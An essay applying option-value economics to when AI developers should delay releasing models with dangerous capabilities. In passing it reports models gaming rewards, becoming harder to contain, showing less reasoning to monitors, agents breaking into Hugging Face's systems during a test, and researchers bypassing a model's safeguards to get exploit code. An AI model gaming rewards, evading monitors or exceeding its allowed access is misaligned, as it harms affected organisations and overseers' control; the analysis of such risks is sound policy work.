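# Option value and irreversibility as reasons to delay access to dangerous AI capabilities

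## The decision to hold a model back

A company that trains a new AI model has to decide who may use it and when, usually on commercial grounds. If the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, the company also has reason to consider delaying access, because some kinds of release are nearly permanent and it will often know more about the danger in six months. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. One early case was about whether to build on wild land that no one could restore afterwards, and they found that keeping such a choice open for a while can be valuable in itself.

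On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released to the public. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and those models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is that models trained by trial and error get better at earning their reward by cheating as they become more capable. Another part is that the newest models show less of the step-by-step reasoning that human monitors used to read for signs of trouble.

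The people Mills spoke to disagree about what to do. Some would stop releasing frontier models (the most capable of their time) and use them only inside the company. Another option under discussion is to limit outside access to products for enterprise work, science or mathematics, while the developer keeps the model itself. Others want the companies to stop training new models because they doubt that anyone will find a way to control them.

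Mills' sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many staff share their view, so the article is good evidence of a serious dispute but weaker evidence of what most employees think. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a recent model whose early training the company had delayed for security reasons.

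The best-known earlier holds were short and ended in release. In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a weaker version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared machine-written misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes that fear as overblown in hindsight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. OpenAI delayed its Astra model for several weeks that summer and launched it on 3 September. Mills' sources doubt that the next hold will end the same way.

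### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause serious harm. The debate is mostly about help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A model's dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from what makes it useful. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. A model that can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it can find the same flaw for an attacker. Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

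OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model's cyberattack skill critical. The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

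The evidence for biology is thinner. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, still stop such a novice. The argument for delay applies when developers know only that their models might be dangerous, as these developers did.

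A model can also do harm without a malicious user. During a test of their hacking skills in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore guards against unauthorised actions by the model during development as well as after release. Keeping a model from the public protects people from misuse by outsiders, but it does little to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions itself.

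### The steps of access

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Four levels are enough for the argument about delay, which depends on who can use the model and whether the developer can later stop them.

The first is *internal use*, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model, sometimes very intensively. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic relies heavily on an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, longer agentic tasks, and generating data. Anthropic calls it one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so Model 2 is an example of internal use but not of a model held back for safety.

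With *limited access*, selected outsiders use the model on the developer's servers. Mythos Preview went to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software, to give defenders a head start over attackers. Governments can also push a developer to limit access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

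*Hosted access* opens those servers to the general public. The developer can still watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts and switch the model off. Researchers call this kind of arrangement "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as the power to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can offer one model at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted security and life-science users, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model, and that Fable has safeguards to block or limit it in risky areas.

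The last case is *open weights*, where a developer publishes the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, copy it, run it where the developer can't see, and train it further, which is a cheap way to remove its safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button".

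### Expected value, updating, discounting and the now-or-never rule

An offshore oil well can introduce the four economic ideas needed here. Suppose a government can permit a well that would earn $8 million, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the rock is weak, in which case a spill will do $50 million of damage.

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here the expected harm is a tenth of 50 million, or 5 million, so the expected value of drilling is 8 − 5 = 3 million. This is what the government would gain per well, on average, if it permitted many like this one, though no single well would produce that amount.

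*Updating* means revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose a seabed survey detects weak rock at eight in ten sites that have it, and raises a false alarm at one in ten sound sites. Of a hundred sites like this one, ten have weak rock, and the survey flags eight of them. It also flags nine of the ninety sound sites. So the chance of weak rock is 8 in 17, about 47 percent, after a bad result, and 2 in 83, a little over 2 percent, after a clean one.

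Those two figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the 10 percent the government started with. The survey is useful because the government can act differently on each result. The well has an expected value of about 6.8 million dollars after a clean result and an expected loss of about 15.5 million after a bad one.

In August, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the critical level, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that it did. OpenAI still released the model because it had spent the intervening weeks strengthening the safeguards. A delay can give a developer time to prepare as well as time to learn, and it helps to distinguish the two.

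*Discounting* means valuing a later gain less than the same gain today. At a rate of 5 percent a year, 8 million dollars next year is worth about 7.6 million now. Discounting hardly matters for the delays that AI companies have announced so far, since a three-month delay at that rate reduces a gain's value by little more than 1 percent. Other losses from waiting are larger.

The simplest way to apply these ideas is the *now-or-never rule*, which says to go ahead if expected benefits exceed expected harms, and otherwise not to. By that rule the government drills today, because the expected net benefit of 3 million is above zero. It would also drill at the 17 sites in every hundred that a survey would have flagged. The mistake is to treat "not today" as "not ever". *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (Livermore 2013) argues that American officials make this mistake in real offshore oil decisions,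 framing the choice as drill or don't drill and mishandling the option to wait.

### The argument for delay and the case against it

Applied to a model with a possibly dangerous capability, the argument has four steps.

1. The harm from release is uncertain. A developer may suspect that its model would give a novice real help with a pathogen and be unable to settle the matter. The steps that follow are easiest to work through when the developer can at least put a probability on the danger. "When the probabilities are unknown or the harm is catastrophic" takes the cases where it can't, or where the worst outcome is too large for averages to be a comfortable guide.

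2. Release is hard to undo. This is plainest for open weights and much less plain for a model on the developer's own servers. "Which kinds of access can be taken back" goes through the steps of access one at a time.

3. Knowledge will improve. Tests, outside research or the passage of time will show more clearly how dangerous the capability is. "What waiting teaches and what only release teaches" examines whether they do.

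4. Delay therefore has a value that the now-or-never rule leaves out. Economists call it quasi-option value, and "What it is worth to learn before an irreversible choice" puts numbers on it.

The conclusion depends on both the second and third steps. If a developer could withdraw a model completely and at no cost, it could release first and learn afterwards. If nobody was going to learn anything, waiting would only postpone the same decision on the same evidence. Economists at the OECD make the general point that uncertainty and irreversibility change the cost-benefit rule only where there is also an opportunity to gather new information. The argument shows that benefits slightly above expected harms are not enough reason to release today, but it does not show that a developer should never release. Developers and governments can also use the time to prepare, for example by repairing software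 before attackers get the same tools. This is a further reason to delay, covered in "Using the delay to build defences and policy".

The most obvious of several objections to withholding a useful model is that people lose its benefits every day. They go without its help in medicine, research and ordinary work, and defenders can't use it to find flaws in their own systems. Limited access helps the organisations that get it but does nothing for the rest. The section "What is lost while access is withheld" covers these losses.

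When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's Logan Graham expected rival companies to release models of similar power within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If a substitute is about to appear, one company's restraint protects people only until it does. The section "How rivals and substitutes cut the value of waiting" quantifies this effect.

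A developer may also wait a long time and learn little. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do. Official waiting periods, such as the vetting of up to 30 days that the US government set out in June 2026, could likewise end before anyone has an answer. "Rules for deciding when to stop waiting" covers this problem.

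The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes that holding a model back is the cautious choice. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model should be even less willing to let that model build its successor. Patel would forbid companies to use any model for that purpose until it had been public for at least 90 days, partly because public use helps developers correct a model's behaviour and alerts governments to what it can do. Patel accepts that companies should first take the time to build safeguards, and objects mainly to their using the model internally during the delay. The four steps assume that a model does no harm while its developer holds it back, which may be false for a model in heavy internal use.

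## What it is worth to learn before an irreversible choice

In the economists' argument about wild land, a government can clear a tropical forest for farming or leave it standing. It has a fair idea of what the crops would earn, but knows much less about what the standing forest is worth, because scientists have studied few of the species in it. In ten years it will probably know more, but it can use that knowledge to decide only if it hasn't already cleared the forest.

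Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when clearing land is irreversible, preserving it gains extra value once the decision maker realises that it may learn more. They called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year under the name "irreversibility effect". In 1989 Michael Hanemann brought this work together and interpreted quasi-option value as the value of information that the owner can use only if they have not yet cleared the land.

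The "quasi" distinguishes the term from the older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 for what people would pay to keep something available that they might one day want. According to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Weisbrod's value comes from risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average result. Arrow and Fisher's argument gives a reason to wait even to a decision maker who cares only about the average result, so a developer need not be risk-averse to accept the case for delay.

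Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea by a different route. A steel plant is worth little to anyone who doesn't make steel, so a firm that builds one can't get its money back if demand falls. Before it builds, the firm is like the holder of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this "real options" approach in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their measure of option value is so similar to the one from environmental economics that economists argued for years about whether the two are the same.

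### The value of waiting over two periods

Economists usually start with a two-period model. The notation here follows Traeger (2013), *What's the Option?*, but the decision is whether to release an AI model and each period is a year.

The variable x₁ is 1 if the developer releases the model in the first year and 0 if it holds the model back, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second year. Irreversibility means that if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. The symbol θ stands for what the developer doesn't know, here whether the model is dangerous. The first year brings a benefit u₁(x₁) and the second brings u₂(x₁, x₂, θ). E[ ] is the expected value over the possible values of θ.

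Releasing now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

The developer has nothing left to decide in the second year, so anything it learns in the meantime is of no use to it. What holding back is worth depends on what the developer will be able to do and know a year later:

- If the choice is now or never, holding back is worth Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].
- If the developer can postpone its decision but will know no more next year, holding back is worth Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)], where "max" picks the better of x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.
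- If the developer will learn θ before it decides again, holding back is worth Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of E and max. A developer that learns nothing has to average over the safe and dangerous cases and then choose one action, whereas a developer that learns θ can choose the better action in each case before the average is taken.

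Traeger uses these quantities to define three option values.

*Quasi-option value* = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0). This is what learning adds, given that the developer has held back.

*Simple option value* = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0). This is what the chance to release next year adds, even if nobody learns anything.

The *Dixit-Pindyck option value* is max{Vˡ(0), V(1)} − max{Vⁿ(0), V(1)}, which is the value of the developer's best choice if it can wait and learn, minus the value of its best choice if it must choose between now and never.

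None of the three can be negative. Quasi-option value can't be because, whatever θ turns out to be, the better of two actions is at least as good as either one, so always picking the better action gives an average result at least as high as either action alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reaches the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. (A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards, such as the maximum of two straight lines.) Quasi-option value is zero when the same action is best whatever θ is, because learning θ couldn't change the decision.

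The decision rule needs one more quantity, the net present value (NPV) of releasing now, which is V(1) − Vⁿ(0). The now-or-never rule is to release if this is above zero. A developer that can wait and learn should release now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns that condition into Traeger's rule:

Release now only if NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value.

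An equivalent rule is to wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero and to return to the now-or-never rule if it is zero.

For simplicity, this arithmetic assumes that the developer learns θ once a year has passed, whether or not it has released anything, and that holding back forfeits only that year's benefits and destroys nothing permanently. "What waiting teaches and what only release teaches" drops the first assumption, and "What is lost while access is withheld" covers reasons to doubt the second.

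### The running example

A hypothetical model brings benefits of 10 a year, in arbitrary units. If it is dangerous, it also does harm of 40 a year, for a net loss of 30. The developer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it is dangerous. The model's effects matter for two years, nobody can withdraw it after release, and the developer doesn't discount the second year.

Releasing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per year, or 4 in total. Never releasing has a value of 0, so under the now-or-never rule the developer releases.

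Suppose instead that the developer holds the model back for a year and learns nothing. It then releases the model on the same odds as before and collects one year's expected benefit, which is 2. But if the developer learns for certain during that year whether the model is dangerous, it can release a safe model and withhold a dangerous one. It has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 from a safe model, and otherwise gains nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as releasing now.

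Quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 2 = 6, and simple option value is 2 − 0 = 2. Their sum, 8, is more than the net present value of 4, so the developer should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 4, the difference between the best plan that includes waiting, worth 8, and the best now-or-never choice, worth 4.

The same 4 is the difference between what the developer gains and loses by waiting. It avoids a 0.2 chance of losing 30 in the second year, worth 6, and gives up the first year, worth 2 on average.

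A year of safety testing is unlikely to give certainty. Suppose instead that it reveals a dangerous model with probability L and never raises a false alarm about a safe one, and that the developer releases the model if testers find nothing. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 from the safe case minus 0.2 × (1 − L) × 30 from a danger the testers missed, or 2 + 6L. Releasing now still has an expected value of 4, so waiting is better when L is greater than one third.

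| Chance that the year reveals an existing danger (L) | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Release now |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Release now |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Wait |

False alarms lower the value of waiting, though not always by much. The seabed survey in the offshore oil example caught eight in ten bad sites and wrongly flagged one in ten good ones. A year of testing with the same accuracy would make waiting worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with 6.8 without false alarms. Both values are well above 4.

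The answer also depends on the initial chance of danger. With perfect learning, waiting beats releasing now if that chance is more than one in seven. Below that, releasing now is better. At one in ten, for example, the developer expects 12 from releasing now and 9 from waiting. Above one in four, the now-or-never rule is never to release, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Waiting still has value in that range. At a chance of one in two it is worth 5, because half the time the developer will learn that it can release safely. This is a reason not to shelve a doubtful model permanently.

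### How people misread a positive quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is never negative, and it is above zero in almost any irreversible decision about which someone may learn something useful, so a positive value isn't enough to justify delay. In the row of the table where testers would catch one danger in four, quasi-option value is 1.5, but the developer should still release now, because releasing is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.5. A company that says a delay has "option value" hasn't justified the delay until it compares that value with what would be lost by waiting.

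The opposite mistake is to release whenever quasi-option value is smaller than net present value. When testers would catch half of all dangers, quasi-option value is 3 and net present value is 4, yet waiting is better because the developer can still collect part of the 4 by releasing next year. Traeger's rule includes simple option value to account for that part.

Quasi-option value also leaves out what people would gain from the model during the year of waiting. Suppose the model is worth 20 in its first year instead of 10. The net present value of releasing now rises from 4 to 14, far above the 8 from waiting. Quasi-option value stays at 6, while the Dixit-Pindyck value falls one for one as the first-year benefit rises, until it reaches zero. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives this omission as one of its main objections to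 using quasi-option value to guide decisions.

Discounting can have the same effect as a large first-year benefit. In one of Traeger's worked examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Building now has a net present value of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff, and building only if it is high, is worth 1.5 before discounting. Waiting is therefore better only if a gain next year is worth more than two thirds of the same gain today. Below that, the right decision is to build now, even though the quasi-option value is still positive.

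Someone who has already compared waiting with acting doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value separately. Some analysts nevertheless count it as one more benefit of preservation, alongside timber or tourism. In the running example, this would mean adding 6 to the 8 that waiting is worth, although the 8 already includes the 6. The OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis warns against this and quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures".

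Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value in real decisions. The OECD manual describes a 2002 estimate by Bulte and colleagues for forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating the ordinary values, such as the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey, Corrigan, Kling and Zhao asked people about paying to improve the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. To act at once instead of taking another year to learn more, respondents implicitly wanted compensation of over 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents and asked about hypothetical payments, so it is weak evidence about the size of quasi-option value. Still, the two results suggest that the value varies widely from case to case, and that a developer can't assume it is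 large.

### Bernanke's bad news principle

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, studied irreversible investment to understand why business spending swings so sharply over the economic cycle. In Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, the rule for a single project is to invest now only if

cost of delay > chance that waiting will reveal the investment as a mistake × expected size of the mistake.

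In the running example, delay gives up the first year's expected benefit of 2. The developer has a 0.2 × L chance of learning that release would have been a mistake, with a loss of 30 in the second year. The right-hand side is therefore 6L, and the developer should release now only if L is below one third, as before.

Under this rule, for a given current return, willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the 1983 article. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news doesn't matter. If the news is good, someone who invested early and someone who waited both collect the profits from then on, so those profits cancel out of the comparison between investing now and waiting.

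Suppose that, in the running example, a safe model will be worth 100 in its second year instead of 10. Releasing now is then worth 76 instead of 4, and waiting with perfect learning is worth 80 instead of 8, so waiting is still ahead by 4. If the benefit instead stays at 10 but the harm from a dangerous model rises from 40 to 60 in the second year, releasing now is worth 0 and waiting is still worth 8, so the lead doubles. A company therefore can't answer the case for a short delay by pointing to how valuable its model will be in later years if all goes well. It has to point to what people would gain from the model during the delay itself, because they lose those gains if the release is delayed.

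Maoz extends the principle to projects that run for many periods and finds that the level of profit at which a firm should enter stays the same when only the profits above it change. For example, a regulation that reduces only very high profits makes a project less valuable but does not change when a firm should start it.

A wider spread of outcomes makes waiting more attractive, even if the average stays the same. For example, a model with half the chance of being dangerous (0.1) that would do twice the harm (80 a year) still has an expected benefit of 2 a year. Waiting with perfect learning is now worth 9 instead of 8, because the developer can release more often and avoids a bigger loss when it doesn't. Bernanke shows that a wider spread on the bad side has this effect whether people enjoy or dislike risk.

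Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision maker expects to learn something. Bernanke gives the example of a country that imports energy, after exporters have unexpectedly formed a cartel. Firms can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they don't know whether the cartel will last. Investment can collapse because they wait to find out, even though building seems more profitable in every period than holding on to their resources.

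Bernanke also covers investments made in stages. The firm should keep investing until the expected gain from waiting to add the next unit equals the cost of the delay. A developer that gives a model to a few vetted organisations before everyone else is doing something similar, although who gets access matters as well as how many.

### The factory example

Dixit and Pindyck introduce their theory with the example of a factory. It costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will go to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

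If the firm builds now, it earns $200 this year and an average of $200 a year afterwards, which is worth $2,200 in all. After paying for the factory it is $600 ahead, so it builds under the now-or-never rule. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up. The factory will then be worth $3,300, for a profit of $1,700. The firm has an even chance of that profit a year from now, which is worth about $773 today. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference between $773 and $600, or $173.

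*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calculates the quasi-option value of the same factory. A firm that had to commit today to building next year, whatever the price, would expect about $545. Learning the price before deciding raises this to $773, so the quasi-option value is $227 after rounding. The two option values differ by about $55, which is what the firm would lose by waiting a year without learning anything.

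Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses the same factory with every price halved, so it costs $800 and is worth $1,100. The right to decide next year is worth $386. A firm that builds today pays the $800 and also gives up that right, so its full cost is $1,186, more than the factory is worth. With other things equal, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 0.88.

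Pindyck tests whether the result depends on the firm's aversion to risk. Suppose the firm could sell future widgets today at the expected price, so that next year's price no longer affected its profit. Building now would still be worth $300 and waiting would still be worth $386. Waiting is worth more because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that would lose money, which insurance against price changes doesn't do.

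More uncertainty can raise the value of a right while making its owner less willing to use it. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. According to Pindyck, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them and produced less. An AI company might similarly see good reason to keep investing in a model it isn't ready to release.

### Whether the two option values are the same

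Fisher argued in the 1997 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2000, that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are formally equivalent. The result would have given environmental economists what Fisher called a "license" to borrow from the large literature on financial options. The intuitive case for equivalence was that the right to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns by waiting, and what it learns is valuable only if the decision is still open.

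Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a flaw in Fisher's proof. Fisher starts from the Dixit-Pindyck definition, the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. In the running example, the best plan with learning is to wait, worth 8, and the best plan without learning is to release now, worth 4, so the difference is 4. But Fisher cancels terms as if the best plan without learning were also to hold back, which is worth only 2. That gives 8 − 2 = 6, which is the quasi-option value. The cancellation is valid only when waiting without learning is better than acting at once.

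Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from waiting without learning anything. In the example, the pure postponement value is 2 − 4 = −2, the loss of the first year. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 6 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 4. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*.

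Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that each side had overlooked a case. The two values can coincide if a decision maker that expected to learn nothing would hold back, and they differ if it would go ahead. In the running example with perfect learning, which case applies depends on the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is 0.3, a developer that expected to learn nothing would never release, and both option values are 7. At 0.2 it would release now, and quasi-option value is 6 while the Dixit-Pindyck value is 4. At 0.1 even a developer that can learn should release now, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0, but quasi-option value is still 3.

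The confusion persists in official guidance. The OECD manual notes that Traeger had shown the two concepts to be distinct, then concludes that economists came to recognise them as the same. Its formula for quasi-option value takes the value of waiting and subtracts the value of acting now or of preserving for ever, whichever is higher. In the running example that gives 4, the Dixit-Pindyck figure, whereas Arrow and Fisher's concept gives 6. Someone who reads that a delay has a quasi-option value of 4 therefore needs to know which formula produced it. The OECD's figure already includes the loss from waiting, so the delay is worthwhile, whereas that loss still has to be subtracted from Arrow and Fisher's.

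*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* recommends dropping quasi-option value because, used alone, it leads to bad decisions on the projects that are hardest to decide. Adding simple option value corrects this, but the sum is just the value of waiting, which an analyst could have compared directly with the value of acting now. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more straightforward decision rule, but finds quasi-option value and simple option value more useful for seeing what a decision trades off.

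Traeger's separation is worth keeping for AI releases because people who agree about a model's benefits may disagree sharply about how much a year of testing would reveal. Readers can't see how much the result depends on the testing estimate if a developer reports only a Dixit-Pindyck value of 4. If the developer's testers would catch half of all dangers instead of all of them, quasi-option value drops from 6 to 3, and the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to 1.

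## Which kinds of access can be taken back

A model can sometimes be withdrawn after its release, although the running example has so far assumed that it can't. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two hosted models for all users worldwide after an order from the US government. It switched them back on less than three weeks later.

### What a developer can undo at each step

When a developer uses a model only internally, it has no outside access to withdraw. It can stop running the model, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that IM1, a research model for internal use only, was the main driver of the break-in at Hugging Face.

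Limited access is the easiest kind of outside access to take back, because the developer knows each user and can close individual accounts. But users keep whatever the model has already produced for them, such as a security team's list of the flaws Mythos found.

A developer can close accounts, switch a hosted model off, or withdraw only part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of help with a cyberattack. When they block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can train the classifiers to catch it. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

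A developer can do none of this with open weights. It can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Licence terms are little help. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this. Governments can't recall those copies either. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints".

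A model can go from hosted access to open weights within days. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, Moonshot could have switched the model off. Other developers have waited much longer, or not at all. According to Commey, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, while the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were published the day the models were announced.

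Kimi K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips, so few people can run their own copy at first. This slows the spread of any danger, but it doesn't give Moonshot a way to withdraw the model. More people will be able to run it if chips get cheaper or someone makes smaller versions.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the order covered the company's own foreign staff. The Council on Foreign Relations called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban". Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone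 within a day.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. The Council on Foreign Relations says the cause of the government's action is disputed. Some people think the government acted because Anthropic shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

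On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so the restored model was slightly less useful than the one Anthropic had withdrawn.

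Several groups said the withdrawal had hurt them or their allies. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse it, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. The order also shut out international partners' defenders (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The British MP Alistair Carns said that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals piloting it (CXM, 2026). These losses are hard to quantify. The analyst firm Twimbit pointed out that most business teams had not built anything serious on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available.

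Some of the damage may have outlasted the ban. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Users who have lost a model overnight have a reason to prefer one that nobody can switch off. In the same month, according to Commey, a US national-security memorandum told government agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling systems that the agencies' missions depend on. A developer that agrees to such terms gives up some of its ability to withdraw access.

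The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in about a day. It was an easy test, though, because the models were new and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company or government would find it harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and software firms had relied on for a year. The power to recall a model may therefore weaken as people come to depend on it, even if the developer can still shut it off.

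The episode is also poor evidence that withdrawing access stops harm, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. But it shows how long a dispute over the evidence can take. On Moonshot's schedule, Anthropic would have been due to publish Fable's weights on 20 June, ten days before the government lifted its order.

### What outlasts a withdrawal

A developer can stop its own copy of a model from giving new answers by switching it off. But if someone has stolen the model's weights, they can keep using it as if the developer had published the weights, and the developer may not know about the theft. Someone can also steal a model that was never released, so holding a model back reduces this risk only to the extent that release would have put the weights in more places or made them a more attractive target.

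Outsiders can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a process called distillation that usually produces an imperfect copy. Tech Policy Press reports that US officials have suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. If the allegation is true, some of those American models' capabilities are now in weights that nobody can recall.

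Users also keep what the model has already told them. This matters less if someone can make the information useless. Attack code stops working on a computer once its owner patches the flaw it exploits, but accurate instructions for making a pathogen remain usable.

Finally, other people learn what is possible. When Anthropic announced how good Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws, rivals and attackers learned that it was worth trying to build a similar model, even though most of them couldn't use this one. To keep this knowledge from spreading, a developer has to keep quiet about the capability as well as hold back the model.

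### Whether safeguards in open weights last

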